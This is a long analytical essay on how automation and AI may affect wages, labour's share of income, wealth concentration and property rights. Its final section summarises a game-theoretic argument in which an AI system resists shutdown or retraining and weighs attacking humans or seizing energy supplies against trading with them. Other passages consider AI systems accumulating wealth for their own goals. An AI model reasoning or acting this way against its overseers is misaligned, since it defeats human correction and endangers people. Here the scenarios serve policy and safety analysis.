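Most people pay for nearly everything out of their wages. Official statistics on labour's share of national income and on hourly pay can show whether the decline so far is relative or absolute. In the United States, labour's share has fallen to its lowest level on record. Real hourly pay kept rising until the end of 2025, then slipped in the first half of 2026.

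### The pay identity

Labour's share is total pay divided by the value of everything produced. Dividing both by the number of hours worked and rearranging gives:

real pay per hour = labour share × output per hour

This is the formula for levels and shares again, applied to one hour of work. Economists call output per hour productivity. For small changes, the growth rates add up:

growth in real pay per hour = growth in productivity + growth in labour share

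American productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If labour's share falls by 1% a year (from 52.8% to about 52.3% in the first year), real pay grows by about 1.1% a year. If both trends continued for forty years, labour's share would drop to about 35%, while an hour's pay would buy 54% more. At that rate of productivity growth, pay would fall only if the share shrank by more than about 2% a year.

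The identity is exact only if we measure pay in the goods that workers produce. Workers spend their pay on consumer goods, whose prices can rise faster or slower than those of business output as a whole. Measuring pay in consumer goods therefore adds a third term, the growth in output prices minus the growth in consumer prices.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) has the figures needed to work out all three terms for American businesses outside farming:

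| | Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | Year to the second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.5% | +2.2% |
| Labour share | −1.3% | −3.4% |
| Output prices relative to consumer prices | +0.4% | +1.1% |
| Real pay per hour | +1.6% | −0.1% |

Productivity grew at a similar rate in both years. Pay stopped growing in the second because labour's share fell much faster.

Automation is probably not the main reason for that sudden fall. If machines had suddenly replaced a lot of workers, productivity should have jumped, but it grew by a modest 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, businesses' prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4% and hourly pay at only 2.6%, while profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose at an annual rate of 43%. The fall looks more like the result of prices rising faster than wages, in which case wages may catch up later.

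Productivity growth then rose to an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, while labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Labour's share must have fallen again unless businesses cut their prices by at least as much.

### The American record

Labour's share of American income stayed near 60% for much of the twentieth century, and most of the decline has come since 2000. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares a share of 63.9% in early 2000 with 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The gap of 11 percentage points is approximate, because the older figure comes from a 2017 publication and the Bureau has revised its data since. Over the period, the share fell by about 0.7% a year. If productivity grew at its long-run average of 2.1% a year, real pay could still grow by about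 1.4% a year.

The labour share was 53.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported as a record low. It then fell to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

A broader measure has also reached a record low. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total income from production and in theory equals GDP. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees' share is below half.

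Over a longer period too, labour's share fell while real pay rose. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, productivity outside farming rose by 20% and real hourly pay by 9%. Pay grew more slowly than productivity because labour's share fell by nearly 7% and consumer prices rose nearly 3% more than output prices.

Real hourly pay fell by about 1.2% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. But Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) reports that real weekly earnings hardly changed in the first half of the year, and that June's reading was the strongest in six years. Half a year of mixed figures during a burst of inflation is weak evidence of a lasting absolute decline. All these figures are averages, so large gains at the top could raise them while most people's pay stagnated.

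### Why the measures differ

The 49.6% and 52.8% figures differ partly because they treat the self-employed differently. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools. The first figure counts only employees' pay, so it leaves out all of her income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts part of it by assuming she earns the same per hour as employees in her sector.

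The Bureau's figure also differs in coverage, because it excludes government, non-profit organisations, households and farms, which leaves about 76% of GDP. Leaving out government lowers the labour share, because statisticians value most government services at what they cost to provide, which is largely pay. But leaving out owner-occupied housing raises the share, because a house provides shelter with hardly any labour.

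Both figures also include depreciation, the value that machines and buildings lose each year. Firms have to spend that money on replacements, so nobody can live on it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units. Employees earn 50, the self-employed earn 6 for their work, and 17 go on replacing machines and buildings. Employees' share is 50%. Including the self-employed raises labour's share to 56%, and measuring it against the 83 units left after depreciation raises it to about 67%.

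Depreciation could matter more as AI spreads. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an essay in an economics newsletter, points out that an AI chip loses value as soon as a better one appears, even if it still works perfectly. Suppose the economy above produces 8 more units a year and uses them all to replace obsolete chips. Labour's share of total output falls from 56% to 52%, although workers and owners each have as much to spend as before.

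### Proposed causes

Reuters lists weaker trade unions, the move of well-paid manufacturing jobs to cheaper countries, automation and possibly AI as causes of the long decline in labour's share of income. Economists have also suggested the growth of very large firms and changes in how statisticians measure income.

One reason to think automation lowered labour's share of income is that, as Hubmer's study found, the share fell most in goods that take a lot of equipment to make. Cheaper equipment would also explain why the decline is so widespread, since it gives firms everywhere a reason to replace workers. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found a downward trend in 42 of 59 countries and attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper investment goods.

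Globalisation alone does not easily explain that pattern. Labour's share fell in China too, where one would expect it to have risen if American workers had lost out only because factories moved there. Globalisation may still explain a good part of the American decline. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found larger falls in industries that faced more competition from imports.

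The growth of large firms can lower labour's overall share of income even if no firm changes the share it pays its workers. Suppose one group of firms pays 70% of its income to workers and another pays 40%. If the second group grows from a fifth of the economy to half, labour's share drops from 64% to 55%. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that much of the American decline happened this way, as sales shifted towards a few very productive and profitable firms. These firms may also use their market power to charge customers more or pay workers less. However, a firm could have become dominant because it automated sooner than its rivals, so this explanation overlaps with the first.

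Some of the decline is an artefact of measurement. Elsby and his co-authors attribute about a third of the fall in the official figure to the way the Bureau estimates self-employed people's pay. Statisticians also used to treat spending on software and research as an ordinary business cost, but now count it as investment and assign the matching income to capital. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) finds that this change accounts for the long-run decline in the United States. Firms do invest more in software and research than they used to, but assigning all the resulting income to capital is partly a convention, since some of it may go to the people who did the research.

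These studies cover the decades before the latest falls, and most economists have not agreed on how much each cause contributed to the decline. The split matters for predicting what comes next, because a decline due to automation would probably continue as machines improve, whereas competition policy might reverse one due to market power.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when their relative prices change. In an example from Economic Forces, if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they used only 5% more, it would be 0.5.

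This number determines what happens to labour's share as capital accumulates. When there is more equipment per worker, each machine earns less relative to a worker. If the elasticity is below one, machines' relative earnings fall by more than their number rises, so capital's share shrinks. If it is above one, they fall by less, and capital's share grows. The ratio of the two incomes follows this formula, where σ is the elasticity:

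capital income / labour income ∝ (capital / labour)^(1 − 1/σ)

For an economy that starts with a labour share of 60%, the formula gives:

| Elasticity | Labour's share after capital per worker doubles | Labour's share after it rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 99% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 13% |

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below one, according to Economic Forces. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of about 1.25 is an exception, and their explanation of the global decline in labour's share depends on it. If most estimates are right, accumulating more of the same kinds of machines should have raised labour's share, so something else must have lowered it, such as machines that do new tasks, more powerful firms or changes in measurement.

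Trammell and Patel argue that AI will make it much easier to substitute capital for labour. The newsletter Economic Forces calls this plausible but argues that capital's share of income can grow without approaching 100%. Savers want a return of perhaps 3–5% a year on top of depreciation, and they stop adding capital when the return drops below that. Rapid progress in AI makes equipment obsolete sooner, which raises the return they need. Capital's share might then level off at 60% or 70%.

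This is a reasonable objection to treating a zero labour share as inevitable, but a zero share is still possible because the same progress could also keep returns high. The low elasticity estimates are not very reassuring, because they come from a period when most machines needed people to operate them. The elasticity could rise as machines take over more tasks. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers stop being scarce once machines can do nearly all tasks, even though the elasticity between tasks is only 0.5.

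### AI and employment

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people.

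The 13% figure comes from comparing occupations within the same firm, so it can't simply reflect trouble at firms that employ many programmers. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, and employment held up better where they use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI can replace graduates' formal knowledge more easily than the practical knowledge experienced workers gain on the job.

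Critics point to other changes at about the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and job adverts for software developers were already falling before ChatGPT's release that November. Comparing occupations within a firm does not fully account for these changes, because a technology firm that stops expanding might well cut back on junior programmers first.

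*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) provides some support for an effect of AI. The study used CVs and job adverts to find firms that had recruited people to introduce generative AI. From 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than because more left. Early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways, so the evidence is not conclusive, but the comparison rules out explanations that affect all firms equally.

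The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a similar pattern on a larger scale in November 2026. According to Axios, they estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to people who were never hired, and suggest AI as a possible cause. To get the 1.5 million figure, they assume that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate. The fall of 700,000 is harder to dismiss because it does not rely on that assumption and happened while other employment was growing.

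A fall in hiring is easy to overlook because jobs that employers never create leave hardly any trace. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, distinguishes it from lay-offs, which show up in unemployment claims, and from pay cuts, which show up in wage data. Chen expects the fall in hiring to be the first effect of AI to appear, and warns that displacement could be well under way before the usual indicators show it.

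Other researchers have found little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, many of them used chatbots and reported saving some time, but the chatbots had no detectable effect on their pay or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet were spreading.

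These findings do not necessarily conflict with Brynjolfsson's. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment reduces total employment by about a quarter of 1%, which is hard to see in national figures. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's. The Danish data end in 2024, when AI systems could do much less by themselves than they can now, so the data are poor evidence about 2026.

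The same arithmetic suggests that lost entry-level jobs explain very little of the recent drop in labour's share. If total employment falls by a quarter of 1%, and the people affected earn less than average, total pay falls by less than a quarter of 1%. By comparison, labour's share fell by 3.4% in a single year.

### Engels' pause

In 1819, the economist David Ricardo told the British Parliament that machinery would not harm workers. Within two years he had changed his mind and written that replacing people with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers" (Krugman, 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*). Economists still disagree about whether this later view was true of his own time, partly because the data are limited.

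The economic historian Robert Allen thinks that Ricardo's worry was largely justified. *Engels' Pause* (Allen, 2009) takes its name from Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. According to Allen, real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1840 while the economy grew, and then began to catch up:

| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +46% | +90% |
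| Real wages | +12% | +123% |

The pay identity implies that labour's share fell by roughly 23% in the first period and rose by about 17% in the second, ignoring differences between price indices. The 12% rise in wages is about 0.2% a year. Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 could have worked until 65 without seeing wages improve much.

Some groups also suffered an absolute decline that the average doesn't show. Handloom weavers' pay fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century as power looms gradually took over their work, and their trade had almost disappeared by the 1860s. Wages for workers in general eventually recovered, but some weavers had died poor by then.

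In Allen's account, new technology made capital more productive, but there was too little capital to equip a growing workforce. Profits rose, and capitalists invested much of the money in factories, railways and cities. By the middle of the century, capital was growing fast enough for wages to rise with productivity. Allen's model assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was well below one, so a growing stock of capital made workers relatively scarce and raised their share of income.

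Other historians have questioned the length and depth of the pause. Gregory Clark's wage index, for instance, rises faster than the one Allen uses. Besides machinery, wars with France until 1815, rapid population growth and tariffs on imported grain held down living standards. Even on Allen's pessimistic figures, average wages did not collapse, but they grew very little while other people became much richer.

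### Extrapolating to full automation

Nineteenth-century machines needed workers to operate them, so investment eventually raised wages. Under full automation, more investment might instead add machines that compete with workers, and Allen's account does not guarantee that wages would then recover.

Rising pay today is weak evidence of what pay would be under full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise with automation before they collapse, so an economist with data only from the first stage might well conclude that automation was good for workers.

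A falling labour share is a poor warning sign too, because it can have causes unrelated to AI. A better sign would be falling pay for people whose skills AI systems have just acquired, combined with rapid productivity growth and no new shortage of workers elsewhere. The American figures for 2026 do not clearly show this combination.

Labour-share statistics also leave out dividends and other income from ownership, so they cannot show whether the people who lose wages are the same people who gain as owners.

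## Ownership: how the holdings of existing owners are diluted

If wages stop covering the cost of living, people can still live on what they own, such as shares, land, rented-out houses and pension funds. But newcomers usually acquire part of the wealth that growth creates, so existing owners' share of total wealth falls even if nobody takes anything from them. This dilution can go on for a very long time without making any owner poorer.

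### A leak in every round of growth

Suppose an economy grows in rounds. In each round total wealth is multiplied by G, and a fraction ℓ of the new total, the leak, goes to people or AI systems that owned nothing before. If the leak reduces every existing owner's share in the same proportion, then after n rounds:

share = original share × (1 − ℓ)ⁿ

holdings = original holdings × [G × (1 − ℓ)]ⁿ

Any leak shrinks existing owners' share, and a 1% leak halves it in 69 rounds. Their holdings still grow as long as G × (1 − ℓ) is greater than 1.

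| Leak per round | Growth per round | Share after 10 rounds, compared with the start | Holdings after 10 rounds, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 100% | 35% | 357 times |
| 50% | 100% | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 6% |

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who posts as "beren", uses the 1% leak to argue that owning capital will not keep people in charge of an AI economy. He guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value in each round, so a few rounds would dilute them almost completely. He also thinks nearly everyone might live far better than today while this happens.

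The third row of the table is more extreme than it looks, because newcomers take all the new wealth. Total wealth grows from 100 to 200 and half of it leaks, so existing owners still have their 100. If newcomers took 60% of the new wealth instead, the leak would be 30% and existing holdings would grow by 40% per round. Dilution by itself therefore cannot push holdings below their starting level. They fall below it only if owners also lose some of their old wealth, perhaps because new technology makes their assets obsolete, they spend too much, or better-informed partners talk them into bad deals.

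### Why newcomers get so much

Millidge's first reason is that economic revolutions change what counts as capital. Capital was mostly farmland before the Industrial Revolution and increasingly factories, mines and railways afterwards, which were riskier than land but could grow much faster. AI could similarly shift value towards compute, AI systems and things nobody has thought of yet, so someone who owns office blocks may end up with a smaller share of total wealth.

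The obvious defence against dilution is to own a share of everything. An index fund does this for the stock market, but it mostly holds established companies, while much of the growth in a revolution comes from new ones. Some new firms are also hard to buy into because they need little money. For example, a manufacturer who buys one mill with a small loan and pays for the second out of profits never has to sell part of the business.

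Owners who supply something essential still can't charge each customer all that it is worth to that customer. Suppose a landlord rents out fields for £100 a year, nearly all that a farmer can make from them. A manufacturer could make £1,000 a year from a mill on the same site. The landlord knows very little about mills and has to compete with other landlords for tenants, so the rent might be £120. The manufacturer keeps the other £880 and can use it to build another mill. Millidge expects AI systems that trade on their own account to accumulate wealth in the same way, even if people own all the capital at the start.

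Finally, managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and someone who owns a small share of each of five hundred companies has little reason to study any one of them. If AI systems run the companies, this gap in knowledge will be wider. People might then lose control of the economy well before they lose ownership of it.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 is a recent example of both the leak and the managers' advantage. The company was five years old, and *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of its seven cofounders had shares worth about $20 billion. Together they own about 13% of the company but control 50.1% of the votes. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held options and other equity worth nearly $250 billion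 at the offer price. But much of the gain went to existing owners. Amazon and Google own stakes worth $316 billion, more than a quarter of the company, so anyone with an ordinary index fund already had a small indirect holding.

These newcomers are people, so their gains dilute other owners without reducing the human share of wealth. The human share falls only if AI systems come to own property, or control it so completely that the human owners no longer benefit. One reply to Millidge is that AI systems that faithfully serve their owners would remove the problem by giving them the best managers and information. Similarly, the aristocracy would probably have done well out of industry if a tenth of all manufacturers and workers had devoted themselves to enriching it. Millidge proposes preventing the emergence of AI systems that pursue their own long-term goals and can copy and support themselves.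 How much existing owners lose therefore depends heavily on whose goals AI systems pursue.

### Europe's landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the landed aristocracy. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. Within two centuries they were a minor force almost everywhere, even though their wealth should have made them ideal investors in factories, canals and railways, which needed enormous amounts of capital.

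Britain is the most useful case because its aristocracy faced no revolution during this time. Agriculture produced about a third of national income in 1801 and about 6% a century later. For most of that time, the decline was relative. Growing towns needed food, and farm rents were higher in the early 1870s than a hundred years before. Then railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America. By the mid-1890s the price of wheat had more than halved, and many landlords' rents had fallen with it. New technology had lowered the value of the old capital itself, which ordinary dilution does not do.

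How much heirs kept depended largely on where their land was. The Grosvenor family's fields became Mayfair and Belgravia, two of the most expensive parts of London, and the family is still among the richest in the country. Owners of coalfields also did well for a long time. Families who had only wheat fields and a large house to maintain often had to sell.

The state caused another part of the loss. The top rate of estate duty, a tax on property left at death, rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. In Ireland, the government lent tenants the money to buy their farms, so landlords gave up their estates but were paid for them. Both processes were lawful and mostly peaceful, unlike the seizures in revolutionary France and Russia. A count of "peaceful" losses therefore includes both those caused by competition from new industries and those caused by political decisions, which an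 owner might have resisted by other means.

It is hard to say how the average noble family fared. Perhaps 3–4 million of Europe's 170–190 million people were nobles in the eighteenth century, whereas England had only 168 peers in 1707. Heirs of a few great houses and stories of murdered royal families are easy to find today, but neither is typical. Millidge thinks that a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

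The comparison overstates the risk to today's owners in one way, because aristocrats could not buy an index fund, and many were slow to invest outside land. But it also understates the risk, because an aristocrat whose estate failed could become a banker or an army officer, or marry into an industrial fortune. Under full automation, people who lose their capital might have no profession to turn to.

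### Patience and the return on capital

Owners also dilute one another, because some save more than others. In the standard economic model of saving, a person who plans ahead lets her consumption grow at this rate:

growth of consumption = (r − ρ) / σ

Here r is the return on capital after depreciation, and ρ is her impatience, the rate at which she discounts later satisfaction. If ρ is 5% a year, she values satisfaction next year about 5% less than the same satisfaction now. The parameter σ measures how much she dislikes uneven consumption. If σ is high, she will not live very frugally now in order to live lavishly later, so her consumption grows slowly even when returns are good.

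Suppose two owners both have a σ of 2, but one has an impatience of 2% and the other has an impatience of 5%. The return on capital might be 20% during an AI boom and 2% after growth has ended.

| | Growth of consumption at a 20% return | Growth of consumption at a 2% return |
|---|---|---|
| More patient owner | 9% a year | 0% |
| Less patient owner | 7.5% a year | −1.5% a year |

After fifty years of boom, the less patient owner consumes about 43 times as much as at the start, and the more patient one about 90 times as much. Their growth rates differ by 1.5 percentage points in both columns, so the less patient owner falls behind equally fast whether or not the economy is growing. This hardly matters to him during the boom, but once growth has ended, his consumption halves every 46 years and tends to zero.

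The return eventually falls because patient owners keep adding capital until it earns no more than their own rate of impatience. Economic Forces points out that any fixed factor, such as land, could be enough to cause this. The less patient owner therefore benefits only as long as the boom lasts, which could be centuries if there is a lot of space to expand into.

Mitra and Sorger (2013) prove a harsher version for households that cannot borrow. The most patient household ends up with all the capital after a finite time, as Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928. The other households in such models live on their wages, so they would have almost no income if human work were worth almost nothing.

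This result can be weaker when newcomers keep arriving. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy that people keep entering with no wealth. Depending on the circumstances, either the most patient people still own everything, or less patient people also keep some of the capital.

These models describe families over many generations and assume that nobody's patience changes. Someone who foresaw that her grandchildren would be destitute might well start saving more. She could also put the family's wealth in a trust that pays out only part of its income, which would make her impatient heirs save as patient ones do.

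### How markets select their survivors

Inaccurate beliefs can reduce an owner's share of wealth as much as impatience can. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) finds that markets gradually transfer wealth to the people with the most accurate beliefs if people can trade claims on every possible event, a condition economists call complete markets. Whether a person keeps a share of the wealth in the long run then depends only on their patience and beliefs.

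Two equally patient investors repeatedly bet on a fair coin, dividing their savings between heads and tails according to how likely they think each is. One correctly puts the chance of heads at 50%, and the other puts it at 60%. When heads comes up, the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When tails comes up, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After one heads and one tails, he has 1.2 × 0.8, or 96%, of his former relative wealth. On average, his relative wealth halves every 34 tosses.

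Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) combines patience and accuracy in a single index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor is the value a person puts on satisfaction next year relative to satisfaction now, and the error is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If a person's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption tends to zero over time. In the coin example the error is about 0.02. If there is one toss a year, the mistaken investor falls behind as fast as someone with correct beliefs whose impatience is about two percentage points higher.

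This looks ominous for human investors who have to compete with AI systems. The 2025 paper *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* adds that fast learners drive out slow ones, and that someone who keeps making even small errors when updating their beliefs fails in the long run.

An owner can avoid most of the danger by matching the market. In the coin example, an investor who divides her money exactly as the market does keeps a constant share of the wealth, however well informed the others are. An index fund does roughly this, but only for assets she can buy, and Millidge objected that the fastest-growing ones are often out of reach. She could also hire an AI adviser as good as anyone else's, provided that it acted in her interest.

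Blume and Easley's result also has limits. It can fail when markets are incomplete, as real markets are. *The Market Organism* assumes that the economy's total output has an upper bound and warns that its conclusions may not hold if output grows too quickly. During the boom, for example, the less patient owner loses share without vanishing.

### Inequality under full automation

Millidge expects newcomers' wealth to far exceed the old fortunes. Trammell and Patel predict the opposite in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They argue that, without strong redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs.

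Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when machines still need workers, capital's share of income tends to shrink as machines accumulate. They compare this to a desert where a small group owns all the oases. If the owners keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. Under full automation, machines would no longer need workers, so accumulating more of them would no longer shrink capital's share in this way.

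The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer people's wealth is largely in their homes, which would gain little from automation, while ownership of company shares is far more concentrated. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the figure for income could reach something like 0.95. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

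Wealth might become even more concentrated because the rich can also invest better. Research that costs $1 million a year uses up 10% of a $10 million fund but only 0.1% of a $1 billion fund. Wealthy investors can also buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing value of technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that firms would rather not reveal. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have even less reason to go public to attract small investors.

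Two of the largest private AI developers have since gone public, SpaceX in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. Small investors can now buy shares that were closed to them when the essay appeared, but only after much of the rise in value. Anthropic's valuation grew from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.1 trillion just after the listing. Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) reports that Amazon was less than three years old when it went public in 1997, while SpaceX was over 24. The United States has roughly half as many listed companies as in the late 1990s, and OpenAI has delayed its own listing. Trammell and Patel's concern still seems justified, although private firms eventually need more money than a few rich investors want to give them.

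Trammell and Patel also think attitudes to risk will matter. Suppose someone can repeatedly bet at even odds and wins 60% of the time. Her wealth grows fastest in the long run if she stakes 20% of it on each bet, following a formula called the Kelly rule. If she stakes half, she will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. Among people who save the same fraction and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly by this rule eventually own nearly everything. Risk attitudes don't affect the long-run outcome in Blume and Easley's model because people there choose how much to save as well as what to buy.

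Millidge's forecast and this one differ mainly over who owns the entrepreneurs. Today, founders and early employees who start with little can become very rich, which breaks up the dominance of old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns, because almost all the profits will go to the owners. If the AI systems can keep what they earn, an enormous amount of wealth could go to them instead.

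The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, thinks it much more likely that AI systems would end up with the capital. If they can own property, he argues, those instructed to accumulate it will earn the best returns. He also finds it odd to assume that property law would survive such a transformation, and Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* agrees. Both objections are to the essay's premises, and thezvi accepts that extreme inequality follows from them.

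Both critics also doubt that inequality would matter so much. Thezvi would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and didn't age, though he worries that great wealth turns into political power. Stratechery asks why anyone would need to own the robots if robots could satisfy every material desire. But a robot's owner has no commercial reason to feed someone who has nothing to offer in return. Thezvi makes the same point, and adds that even a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy.

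### Who owns too little

In the leak model, growth multiplies whatever people already have. That does nothing for the roughly 25% of Americans who, according to Trammell and Patel, have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares at all. Publicly traded shares held by American households were distributed as follows in 2023:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all stock held |
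|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

An average household in the top 1% therefore held about 2,700 times as much stock as an average household in the bottom half.

People who own something can still have too little to live on. Suppose that necessities cost $30,000 a year, that capital earns 5% after inflation, and that there are no wages. Someone with $600,000 can live on the returns indefinitely. Someone with $700,000 who spends the same amount will have about $1.2 million after 37 years, while someone with $500,000 will have nothing left. The person with $500,000 may be just as patient as the one with $700,000, but she has to spend 6% of her wealth in the first year to get by. Without wages she can't rebuild her savings, so her decline is terminal unless somebody helps her.

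The threshold depends on the return on capital and the cost of necessities. If returns rise to 20%, $150,000 is enough. If AI systems also bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost four times as much, she needs $600,000 again. Someone who expects a boom would therefore want to own shares in the companies that benefit, and perhaps some land.

The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually the home they live in. Owning a house protects them against rising rents, which lowers the income they need, but they still have to pay for food. A house is also not necessarily a good investment in land. Trammell and Patel note that the median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect the building and its nearness to other people, which account for most of that price, to matter less in an automated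 economy.

Young people would find it particularly hard to build wealth. Today they start with little, work, and save part of their pay for retirement. Without wages, a child whose parents left her nothing would have no income to save, and a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect inheritance to become far more important, and think parents may have to hand over wealth long before they die.

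The same applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, largely by combining imported equipment with plentiful labour. If labour is no longer needed, a country's income depends mostly on how much capital its people already own. Natural resources would help some countries, but they earn only around 5% of world income and often belong to foreigners, who own about half of them in South Africa.

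## Property rights when owners no longer produce anything

A retired shareholder can live on her dividends because courts and police will stop anyone who tries to take her shares. If AI systems did all the work, everybody would be in her position. Even a tiny share of a much larger economy could make people rich, but they would have nothing if the AI systems, or whoever controlled them, could take it.

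### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, under which AI systems own nothing and companies may delete them at will. It considers a future AI system whose goals differ from those of the company that owns it. The company wants to switch the system off or retrain it, and the system has reason to prevent this. In the paper's illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

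Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AI systems could then trade, for example a vaccine for some computing time. In their game-theoretic model, each trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, but they can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

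Impatience can make attacking the better choice for an AI system, however many trades it expects. Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less to the system than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so the system should attack. Peace requires a discount below 0.06% per trade, which is about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only about 3% a year with one trade a week.

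The argument also requires people to have something to sell. They could sell the resources they own, but only once. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems would then have no reason to keep the peace unless human work was still worth buying. To argue that it would be, they rely on comparative advantage. An AI system might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, to save its computing power for its own goals.

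This works if the AI system is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people use up what it lacks, and it would do better to take over the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI system would end an energy shortage, perhaps by developing nuclear fusion.

Even useful workers might lose their property, because an AI system has to compare what it would gain from trading with them to what it would gain from taking what they own. Someone whose work is worth $100 a day might own land worth millions.

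Fighting also destroys resources. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. But if AI systems had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, they could expect about 98% from fighting. People could then hold at most about 2% before an attack became worthwhile, though in a large enough economy that could still be a fortune.

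### The fear of being next

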